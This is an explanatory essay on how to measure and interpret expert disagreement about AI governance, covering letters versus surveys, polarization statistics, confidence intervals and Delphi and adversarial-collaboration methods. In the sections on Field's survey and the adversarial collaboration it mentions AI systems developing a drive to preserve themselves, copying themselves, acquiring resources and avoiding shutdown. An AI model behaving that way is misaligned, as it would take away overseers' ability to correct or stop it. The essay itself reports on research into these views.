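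A letter has some advantages over a survey as evidence. It shows who holds a view. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, all of whom can influence what their companies do. Signing is a commitment, because colleagues, investors and governments can later hold a named person to the position. Each signatory can also see who else has signed. An engineer who privately favours restraint but thinks nobody else does has little reason to speak up. A published list of names gives that engineer more reason to do so, which an anonymous percentage probably would not.

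But the share of staff who agree is unknown. The signatories would be about 10 percent of eligible staff if 12,000 employees could have signed, and 2 percent if 60,000 could have (both totals are hypothetical). Those who did not sign may disagree with the statement, may never have seen it, may fear for their jobs, or may think it too weak. An anonymous survey of a random sample of the same staff could estimate the size of each of these groups, and could include people who think that slowing down would do harm.

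People drafting a letter also choose wording that will attract signatures, whereas survey designers should choose wording that lets people disagree. "Pace" works well in a letter because it suits both someone who wants a pause this year and someone who wants a plan for one, but in a questionnaire it would hide the difference between them.

The 1,171 signatures are strong evidence that support for preparing a slowdown reaches the top of several competing companies. They neither contradict the 2023 survey, in which 38.4 percent of researchers wanted faster progress, nor confirm the reported majority of November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, stated a stronger view in a blog post quoted by Axios, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. That statement is better evidence of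 what OpenAI may do than another few hundred signatures would be, but it isn't evidence of what most researchers think.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

The main argument against slowing down is that it would give the lead to China. President Trump made this argument to reporters in September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Hendrix quotes him as saying that the United States is ahead of China and that he wants "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI, wins". Axios quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

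Trump also said that "we can put guardrails", so someone can oppose a slowdown without opposing every safety measure. An expert who reasons the same way could endorse every company practice that wouldn't slow AI development, among the 50 in the 2023 survey on best practices, and still answer that a slowdown would raise the risk.

The argument is that if the United States slows down and China does not, China will take the lead, and the world will be worse off or more dangerous. Someone can accept that China would not slow down and still doubt that it would take the lead, for example because American companies are far enough ahead to lose some time and keep their lead, or because Chinese developers depend partly on American models and chips. Whether a Chinese lead would be worse depends on whose interests count. It could be bad for American power but make little difference to the chance that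 AI escapes human control, if Chinese developers would be about as careful as American ones.

Many supporters of pacing agree that acting alone is a bad idea. Gao wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and the statement mentions the competitive pressure on each company and country. The signatories therefore asked for an international effort. They disagree with the president more about whether China could be brought into an agreement than about what would happen if America slowed down alone.

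TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", which suggests that it saw the proposal as a way to hold China back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* says that competing incentives within the industry could make a slowdown unlikely. Both are reasons to doubt that a joint slowdown will happen, but neither is a reason to think that it would do harm. If the survey question is simply "Should AI development slow down?", the answers will mix doubts that a slowdown will happen with beliefs that it would be harmful.

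*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. The paper proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they see and which ways of addressing them are most promising. It predicts many contradictory responses and no clear majority at present, but expresses hope for unexpected common ground between experts in the two countries.

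Such a survey would be most useful if it asked every expert about two slowdowns, one by the United States alone and one that China joins under inspection. Experts who expect harm from the first and benefit from the second disagree with supporters of pacing mainly about diplomacy. A treaty with China would not address the objections of experts who expect harm from both, like the 2023 respondents who wanted faster progress everywhere.

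## Measuring how far the answers spread

Surveys often report only an average rating for each measure. A panel that agrees a measure helps can have the same average as a panel in which many members think it does harm.

### Three panels with the same average

Suppose three panels of 100 experts rate a measure from −3 (greatly raises risk) to +3 (greatly lowers risk), with 0 for no effect. In the unanimous panel, everyone answers +1. In the half-neutral panel, 50 people answer 0 and 50 answer +2. In the divided panel, 60 people answer +3 and 40 answer −2.

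| Panel | Mean | Lowers risk | No effect | Raises risk | Standard deviation | Agreement *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | +1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half-neutral | +1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Divided | +1 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 2.45 | −0.31 |

In the divided panel, nobody mildly favours the measure and 40 people expect harm. A funder who saw only the mean would think that each panel mildly favoured it.

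The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In the divided panel, 60 answers lie 2 points above the mean and 40 lie 3 points below it, which gives √(0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9) = √6, or about 2.45. The highest possible value on this scale is 3, which occurs when half the panel chooses each end.

The last column shows the coefficient of agreement, *A*, which Cees van der Eijk proposed in 2001 for ordered rating scales. It equals 1 if everyone gives the same answer, 0 if the answers are spread evenly over the scale, and −1 if half the panel is at each end. *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin 2023) shows how to calculate it by dividing the answers into layers. To form a layer, the method finds the smallest number of answers in any category that still has some, and removes that many from every such category. It repeats this until no answers remain.

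Each layer then gets its own score. Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, give the formula as

*A* = *U* × (1 − (*S* − 1) ÷ (*K* − 1))

where *K* is the number of categories on the scale and *S* is the number that the layer uses. *U* measures how close the layer comes to having a single peak:

*U* = ((*K* − 2) × *TU* − (*K* − 1) × *TDU*) ÷ ((*K* − 2) × (*TU* + *TDU*))

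*TU* and *TDU* are based on the sets of three categories of which the layer uses exactly two. *TDU* is the number of these sets in which the unused category lies between the other two, and *TU* is the number of remaining sets. If there are no sets of either kind, *U* is 1. The overall *A* is the average of the layers' scores, weighted by the number of answers in each layer.

The divided panel's first layer has 40 answers at −2 and 40 at +3. Four empty categories lie between them and one lies outside, so *U* = (5 × 1 − 6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = −0.76, and the layer scores −0.76 × 5/6 = −0.63. The remaining 20 answers are all at +3 and score 1. The overall result is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.31.

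A report should always include the shares of positive, neutral and negative answers, because neither the standard deviation nor *A* alone can show whether experts disagree about the sign. For example, a panel split evenly between −1 and +1 and a panel split evenly between +1 and +3 both have a standard deviation of 1 and an *A* of 0.47, the same as the half-neutral panel. Yet half the members of the first panel expect harm, while nobody in the second does.

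In tests on artificial data, Di Martino and colleagues found that *A* could also miss two clear peaks if they were close together. The standard deviation is easier to explain, but it treats every step on the scale as equal. The step from "no effect" to "lowers risk somewhat" counts the same as the step from "no effect" to "raises risk somewhat", although only the second answer means that the expert expects harm.

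### An index that counts opposing pairs

Another approach is to count only pairs of people who stand on opposite sides of neutral. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, asked 60 researchers who study polarization to score 15 sets of answers on a five-point scale from 0 (not at all polarized) to 100 (completely polarized). They left out two respondents who seemed to have misunderstood the task, then looked for the weights that best reproduced the others' average scores. If *n*₁ to *n*₅ are the numbers of people choosing each answer and *n* is their total, the index is

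*P* = (2.14 × *n*₂*n*₄ + 2.70 × (*n*₁*n*₄ + *n*₂*n*₅) + 3.96 × *n*₁*n*₅) ÷ (0.0099 × *n*²)

The neutral answers, *n*₃, appear only in the total. Koudenburg and colleagues also tried including pairs on the same side of neutral, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", but found that the best weight for them was zero.

Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, consider this a serious limitation. They point out that *P* is zero for a population in which 10 percent are neutral, 40 percent agree and 50 percent strongly agree, even though its members have not reached consensus. That is a fair complaint if *P* is used to measure disagreement in general, but zero is the right answer if the question is whether experts disagree about whether a governance measure helps or harms, because nobody in that population is on the negative side.

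The weights themselves are less secure. When Koudenburg and colleagues recalculated them without one of the 15 examples, the weight for the mildest opposing pairs fell from 1.07 to 0.63. (The formula shows these weights doubled, so 1.07 appears as 2.14.) They derived the weights only for five-point scales. For the three invented panels, which use a seven-point scale, a simpler measure serves the same purpose. The chance that two members picked at random are on opposite sides of neutral is 48 percent in the divided panel and zero in the other two.

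*P* and the standard deviation often rank sets of answers similarly. *A Polarized Discourse* reports correlations of about 0.88 between them in three studies. The two measures can still differ a good deal for a particular question.

### AI researchers on regulating AI that may have experiences

Published surveys rarely include enough detail to calculate all these measures. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions about whether AI systems could have subjective experience, which means perceiving and feeling from their own point of view. Each respondent rated seven of fourteen statements about governance and risk from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know".

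The 253 researchers who rated the statement that governments should pass regulation now gave it a mean rating of −0.09, with a standard deviation of 1.35. Although the mean is close to zero, the standard deviation shows that they weren't all indifferent, and it can be used to calculate the minimum number who took a side.

The average squared rating equals the standard deviation squared plus the mean squared, here 1.35² + 0.09², or about 1.83. Squared, a neutral answer is 0 and any other answer is at most 4, so at least 1.83 ÷ 4, or 46 percent, of respondents must have agreed or disagreed. Because the mean is nearly zero, the two sides must also nearly balance. The smallest shares consistent with this mean and standard deviation are about 21 percent agreeing and 25 percent disagreeing.

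The mean and standard deviation do not show how large the two camps were. If 20 percent had strongly agreed, 25 percent had strongly disagreed and 55 percent had been neutral, the mean would have been −0.10 and the standard deviation 1.34, almost the same as the real figures. In fact, only 15 percent were neutral, as the full results in the table below show. *A* and *P* are calculated from the published shares.

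| "Governments should pass regulation now" | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 41% | 66% |
| Neither | 15% | 15% |
| Disagree | 40% | 17% |
| Don't know | 4% | 3% |
| Mean | −0.09 | +0.81 |
| Standard deviation | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Agreement *A* | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Opposing pairs *P* | 48 | 34 |

The standard deviations of the two groups are close, but the researchers were split almost evenly while the public favoured regulation by about four to one. *P* separates the groups better. But an even spread over all five answers would score 46, so the researchers' score of 48 does not mean that they formed two opposing camps.

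These figures don't show whether the 40 percent who disagreed thought regulation would do harm. They may have thought it premature, since 78 percent of researchers rejected the statement that governments should never regulate such systems. When the statement was that governments should pass regulation once such systems exist or soon will, 38 percent agreed and 43 percent disagreed. Some of those who disagreed probably opposed regulation, but others may have wanted it sooner.

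Dreksler and colleagues also note that they cannot tell whether support for governance came from concern about harm to people, harm to AI systems or something else.

### How much chance matters in a small panel

In the 2023 survey on company practices, 5 of 51 respondents disagreed that companies should register large training runs with a government body. Suppose five had instead said that registration would do harm. That would be 10 percent of the panel, but the share in the group it was drawn from could be quite different, because another draw of 51 people might have included two or nine who expected harm.

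A 95 percent confidence interval shows how large this effect could be. For small panels, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share observed, *n* is the number of respondents and *z* is 1.96. For 5 of 51, it runs from about 4 to 21 percent. The wider group could therefore contain one person in 25 who expects harm, or one in five. With 50 of 510 the interval would be much narrower, at about 8 to 13 percent.

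The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 2 to 18 percent for 5 of 51. It fails when nobody reports harm, because it then gives an interval of 0 to 0 percent, which implies that no expert anywhere expects harm. The Wilson interval for 0 of 51 runs from 0 to 7 percent. The difference matters for the most popular company practices, where one or no respondents disagreed, because a small panel can easily miss a view that one expert in 20 holds.

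In the survey on subjective experience, the 95 percent interval for the researchers' mean rating runs from −0.26 to +0.07, so even with 253 ratings we can't tell whether AI researchers as a whole leaned for or against regulation now.

These intervals assume that the researchers drew the panel at random from a group they could define. Dreksler and colleagues came close by inviting 10,550 people at random from a list of those who had published in leading machine learning venues in 2022. Their invitation said only that the survey was related to AI, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to open the survey. But only 6.2 percent of those who received the invitation took part, and the interval does not account for any difference between them and those who did not.

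When organisers choose a panel by hand, it is often unclear what wider group the interval would describe. Schuett and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, invited people for their expertise, and another team would have invited different people. The safest statement about such a panel is that 5 of these 51 people expected harm. An interval can still be useful for showing that a gap of two or three answers means little, but the report should explain that the interval doesn't describe experts in general. If the 51 people are all the members of a committee and the question is what the committee thinks, there is no sampling error.

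A hand-picked panel can also show which governance measures divide it most, because the same people rate each one. *What polarizes citizens?* compares 817 questions this way, using *A* to gauge how divided a non-random online panel in Germany was on each. A similar comparison for AI governance could show that chip controls divide a panel more than incident reporting does, although the order might differ for another panel.

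### Experts who agree but are unsure

All the statistics so far describe differences between experts. A panel can agree completely and still not know whether a governance measure helps. If every member puts the chance that it helps at 55 percent, the answers have no spread, but each member still thinks there is a 45 percent chance that it does not help.

Now suppose that 55 members are certain that the measure helps and 45 are certain that it does not. The average probability is again 55 percent, but nobody in this panel has any doubt. Both panels can be described with one equation. If *p*ᵢ is each expert's probability that the measure helps and *p̄* is the panel's average, then

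*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty in the panel's average forecast. On the right, the average measures each expert's own uncertainty, and the variance (the standard deviation squared) measures the disagreement among the experts.

| What the experts say | Average | Doubt within experts | Disagreement between experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
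| Everyone says 55% | 55% | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 55 say 100%, 45 say 0% | 55% | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Half say 90%, half say 20% | 55% | 0.1250 | 0.1225 | 0.2475 |

If everyone on a panel says 55 percent, a debate among them is unlikely to help much, and research on the measure itself would be more useful. If half say 90 percent and half say 20, it makes sense to find out first what each side knows or assumes that the other does not.

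Real answers usually combine doubt and disagreement. In the survey on subjective experience, 265 AI researchers estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. Their mean estimate was 34 percent, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The total uncertainty is 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.22, and the variance between researchers is 0.32², or about 0.10. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 45 percent of the total. The other 55 percent or so is each researcher's own doubt, which the spread of answers doesn't measure. This split is approximate because the calculation takes every stated probability at face value.

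Economists have studied the same problem in professional forecasts. *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* shows that a group's total uncertainty equals its disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks affecting them all. How well disagreement measures uncertainty therefore depends on how far ahead people are forecasting and how stable conditions are. Both are reasons for caution about using disagreement to measure uncertainty in AI governance. Experts who judge a licensing rule over ten years all face the same unknowns, such as who will govern the United States and whether China will adopt a similar rule. These unknowns can leave all the experts unsure without making their answers differ more.

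Some ways of reporting results make doubt and disagreement look the same. *Definition of Consensus* describes a nine-point scale from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which runs from harm outweighing the expected benefit to benefit outweighing the expected harm. The label "uncertain" covers both scores of 4 to 6 and any item on which the panel reaches no consensus. An item could therefore get this label because all the members were unsure, or because half were sure of benefit and half of harm.

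### Collecting both

The simplest remedy is to ask each expert for an answer and for their confidence in it. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* asked economists whether and how strongly they agreed with a statement about a vaccine mandate, and how confident they were. Since September 2022, the Clark Center has also used "measurable" for effects whose direction is clear and "substantial" for effects large enough to matter. Survey designers can use these terms to separate an effect's direction from its size, because an economist can agree that a policy has a measurable effect but deny that the effect is substantial.

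However, the middle option on the economists' answer scale is "uncertain", with "no opinion" available separately, according to the Economics Observatory. An economist who is confident that a policy has almost no effect may find that neither fits.

Confidence ratings are also hard to interpret. When Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers how confident they were in their forecasts, the median answer was 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, or roughly "somewhat confident". This rating does not measure how far off their forecasts might be. Someone who has studied a measure for years may be very confident that it has close to a 50 percent chance of helping, while a newcomer may answer 50 percent because they have no idea.

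Asking for probabilities avoids much of this ambiguity. The licensing question proposed earlier could continue as follows:

> Divide 100 points among these outcomes according to how likely you think each is.
>
> - The rule lowers the probability of more than one million deaths from AI by the end of 2037.
> - The rule has little or no effect on that probability.
> - The rule raises that probability.
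>
> If you spent a month studying the rule, how many points would you expect your answer for "lowers" to move, up or down?

An expert who gives 55, 5 and 40 points thinks the rule will probably help but sees a serious chance of harm. One who gives 5, 90 and 5 is confident that it will hardly matter. Asking experts how far they expect their answers to move after a month of study separates a considered 55 from a guess, since the newcomer would probably expect to move much further than the veteran.

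Researchers can then report how many experts give more points to "lowers" than to "raises", how many do the reverse, and how many put the two within 10 points of each other. They can also use the equation to separate doubt from disagreement for each outcome. For a panel of about 50, they could publish each person's points anonymously, so that readers can see whether an average of 55 comes from 50 people who are unsure or from two groups who are sure of opposite things.

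## Delphi panels and adversarial collaborations that look for the reasons behind disagreement

When a panel splits over whether a measure helps or harms, what to do next depends on why its members disagree. New evidence can settle a dispute about facts, but it won't help people who want different outcomes, or who have read the question differently and may not disagree at all. The licensing rule for large training runs proposed earlier could divide experts in four ways:

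| Difference in | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many developers outside the United States can already train models above the threshold | A count |
| Causal models | Whether refusing a licence makes careless developers more careful or drives them abroad | Experience with similar rules, or forecasts that turn out right or wrong |
| Values | Whether a lower chance of catastrophe justifies giving officials power over research | Not evidence; a decision-maker has to choose |
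| Meaning of the question | Whether the rule covers American companies that train their models abroad | Rewriting the question |

People can interpret a question differently even when it looks clear. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, gives the example of a die. One side definitely has a star, and three others might. Asked how confident to be that a star will come up, a person could reasonably say 1/6, because only one star is certain. Asked whether a star could come up, the same person might say 4/6. Two experts who put the risk from AI at 2 percent and 30 percent may differ in the same way, if one counts only demonstrated dangers and the other counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

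*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments that leading AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It suggests that they disagree mainly because they have different causal models, forecasts and ideas about intelligence and control, not because their morals conflict. But people may not state all their motives in public, and the analysis covered AI's risks, not measures against them. Values probably matter more in disagreements about laws, because a law burdens particular people.

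### Why the future cost of AI matters for compute governance

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) reports that foreign policy experts were split on how many actors will be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected that ability to remain with a few actors, 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors, and few chose anything in between.

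The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the split probably reflects two views of how AI will develop. One is that better AI will keep requiring larger models, more data and more computing power, so only a few developers will be able to afford it. The other is that new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs will make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

How well compute governance works depends on which view is right. Suppose training a certain dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations in 2028. If better algorithms cut that requirement by a quarter each year, training the same model will take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2032. A regulator could lower the licensing threshold to match and still have only a few developers to inspect. If the requirement instead falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by 2032. The regulator would then have to inspect a great many runs, most of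 them harmless, or leave the dangerous ones uninspected.

Two experts who share every value could therefore disagree about whether a licensing rule helps or harms. One who expects the faster fall may think it does harm, because it burdens careful developers, misses careless ones and gives the government false confidence, while one who expects the slower fall may think it lowers risk.

Someone's side of the 46–54 split does not determine their view of chip controls, though. A person who expects AI to spread may want controls all the more, to gain a few years before it does. A person's forecast may also depend on the policy they expect, since someone who expects governments to restrict chips has a reason to expect AI to stay with a few actors. Asking for a forecast under each policy would separate expectations about policy from expectations about whether AI will spread.

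Experts can also agree that frontier AI will stay concentrated but disagree about whether that is good. A few large developers are easier to inspect, but they may become powerful enough to influence their inspectors. Respondents named this danger, regulatory capture, among their top concerns.

### Beliefs that go together

The Council on Foreign Relations had to infer the reasons for the split it found. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for reasons by asking the same people about several beliefs. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 responded, mostly academic machine learning researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and these average ratings come from four of them:

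| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. All three groups tended to reject the claim that safety work wastes time, which fits the wide support for company safety practices in other surveys.

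The belief about switching AI off is also associated with views on pace. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated that statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build AGI. The belief is therefore a plausible reason for the disagreement about slowing down, but wanting AGI soon could instead make people more willing to believe that they could control it.

The beliefs in each cluster are less closely related than the labels suggest. Field's cluster diagram links beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, which is no stronger than the link between timelines and risk estimates in the summit survey. Only about ten respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

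Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them. If ignorance explained the disagreement, explaining the arguments should reduce it. An adversarial collaboration described below tested this.

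Field and colleagues held 25 interviews in August and September 2025 in which researchers explained their reasons in their own words. Twenty interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Almost all favoured transparency as a remedy, but they disagreed about regulatory "red lines" that would trigger a major response. Some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Compared with staff at the leading companies, academics were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities.

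Interviewees also disagreed about whether companies would release AI systems that can do AI research. In twelve interviews, researchers argued that companies would keep such systems to themselves to stay ahead of competitors. In ten, they argued that the need for money would push companies to release them. The disagreement matters because a rule that requires an audit before public release would miss a dangerous system that never leaves the company. Ten of the 25 interviewees joined through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, which is another reason not to read these counts as shares of researchers in general.

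### How a Delphi study works

A Delphi study is a survey with several rounds in which respondents, unlike interviewees, can exchange arguments, and they do so without meeting. They first rate each item privately and explain their ratings. The organisers then show everyone the distribution of ratings and the comments, without the commenters' names. Respondents can revise their ratings in the next round, and the process usually stops after two or three rounds. It produces final ratings, a list of items on which the panel agrees, and a collection of arguments.

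Anonymity keeps respondents from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still defer to the majority. Someone who sees that 80 percent of the panel disagrees may revise their answer because the comments contain a good argument or because they don't want to be an outlier, and the revision looks the same either way. Organisers can ask people why they changed an answer, or show a random half of the panel the comments without the distribution of answers. If answers converge much more in the half that also sees the distribution, conformity is a likely cause.

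When panelists drop out, a panel can appear to move toward agreement even if no one has changed their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 panelists say in the first round that a measure does harm. If 15 of them and 5 of the others leave before the next round, the share who say it does harm falls from 30 percent to 19 percent (15 of 80). Organisers should therefore report changes only for people who answered both rounds, and compare the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

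### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79 percent) completed all three. For most questions, respondents rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. Between rounds they saw one another's comments, with a summary above them, and charts of the ratings. AI wrote the published example of a summary. A summary like this saves time, but it can influence answers if it gives one argument more space than another.

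Respondents rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how much responsibility each group had for addressing it. Agreement was lowest in the middle of the scale. The panel reached consensus 81 percent of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent when it was "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers defined consensus. At least 90 percent of ratings had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent had to be exactly on it (the supplement says 50 percent). If the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half the panel must have chosen 5, so the ratings automatically meet or nearly meet the second condition. If the median is 3, the panel could split 40–20–40 between 2, 3 and 4. These ratings would all be within one point of the median but would fail the test because only 20 percent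 of the panel chose 3.

On severity, experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI. The paper gives the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so it does not show whether reading the comments brought respondents closer together. Others could check this using the data the researchers have published.

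The researchers considered the disagreements about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They considered those about responsibility largely normative. Data on AI incidents would not settle, for example, how much responsibility AI developers should bear. One respondent compared AI to a knife and warned that manufacturers blamed for knife crimes will end up making blunt knives. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, which they thought should bear most of the responsibility for misinformation.

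Some disagreement came from different interpretations of the questions. On the welfare of AI systems, respondents disagreed about whether they were assigning responsibility for harm done to AI systems or for harm done to humans. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

Respondents estimated the chance of catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) by 2030, with and without "pragmatic" efforts to reduce risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was about 22 percent without these efforts and about 12 percent with them. But the researchers did not specify any laws or safeguards, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ones. They also acknowledge that they did not ask which mitigations would work. The panel therefore expected pragmatic efforts to help, but its members may not have agreed on which efforts are pragmatic.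 The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study on mitigations, and adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a Delphi study cannot resolve.

### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

The organisers of a standard Delphi study seek agreement, which can be a poor aim if the question involves values. In a policy Delphi, they seek opposing positions and the assumptions behind them. They recruit people with different interests and ask them to rate policies on several scales, typically including how desirable and how likely each policy is. The study produces a range of policy options with arguments for and against them.

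In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used this method to study European AI governance. In April 2024 they invited 203 policymakers, academics, think tank staff and people from industry. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, which focused more on specific policy options.

The panel agreed that implementation and enforcement will matter more than technical details or scope in determining whether European AI rules stay useful as technology changes. Experts also tended to think the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen.

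Ojanen and colleagues showed respondents only some general findings from the first round, because there were many comments and they wanted to explore more options rather than encourage agreement. They also let new people join in the second round, who had no earlier answers to revise. These choices were reasonable, but they gave respondents little chance to answer one another's arguments, so the exercise was closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi panel.

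Also, only 12 of the original 22 respondents returned for the second round, and only one person from industry answered it. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic differences between the 12 returning and 7 new respondents, but with groups this small they could have noticed only very large ones. They counted more than 80 percent agreement as high consensus, which takes 16 of the 19 panelists, so one person's change of mind could remove the label.

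### The IDEA protocol

Experts in a Delphi study can read a puzzling comment but can't ask its author what it means. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a conversation between two private estimates:

- *Investigate*: Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
- *Discuss*: A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts discuss why they differ, share evidence and agree on what the question means.
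- *Estimate*: Each expert privately gives new values. Nobody has to agree with the group.
- *Aggregate*: The organisers combine the final estimates, usually by averaging them.

In a hypothetical panel, three experts put the probability that the licensing rule would raise risk at 10, 20 and 60 percent, an average of 30. The pessimist explains that developers could move their training runs abroad. The two optimists had not considered this and raise their estimates to 25 and 30 percent. The group also agrees to assume that the rule covers American companies wherever they train, and the pessimist comes down to 35. The average is still 30 percent, but the estimates are much closer together, and the experts have learned that they disagreed because two of them had overlooked a possible response to the rule and because its scope was unclear.

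Discussion can also make answers worse. A confident speaker may persuade the others with a bad argument, and private second estimates only partly protect against this. The facilitator has to draw out quieter members and ask for reasons against the majority view. If every member has overlooked the same fact, discussion is unlikely to reveal it. The method also suits estimates better than values, since averaging a 10 and a 60 on how much power officials should have doesn't establish what anyone ought to do.

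### Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side must show it can describe the other's view fairly, often with help from a neutral moderator. The two sides then agree in advance on what evidence would move each towards the other, and may run a study to obtain it. The result can be a joint paper or a list of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's views.

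In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting shorter-term events, and the other two were specialists in related fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

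Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-on-one call with someone from the other group. They began by summarising each other's views, then looked for possible cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. Together with the organisers, they produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four for more careful work. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

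Views hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2 percent) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4 percent).

The small changes in estimates are not much evidence of persuasion either. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error, and the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three cited the response of policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because the shift in public attention had made a slowdown more likely. That participant evidently thought public concern and a slowdown would reduce risk, although the organisers had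 not asked about either as a policy.

Each group could summarise the other's main arguments well. This is moderate evidence against the idea, which Field's survey had left open, that sceptics are unconcerned because they have not understood the case for worry. Participants may still have lacked some deeper understanding that takes more than two months to acquire.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which people often argue about, were weaker cruxes.

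A crux can't be expected to move anyone far in a direction they already foresee, which helps explain why the figure is only 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25 percent. An event with a 20 percent chance of happening would lower this person's estimate to 6.2 percent. If it does not happen, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). The event would change the estimate a lot, but this person would more likely end up slightly more worried.

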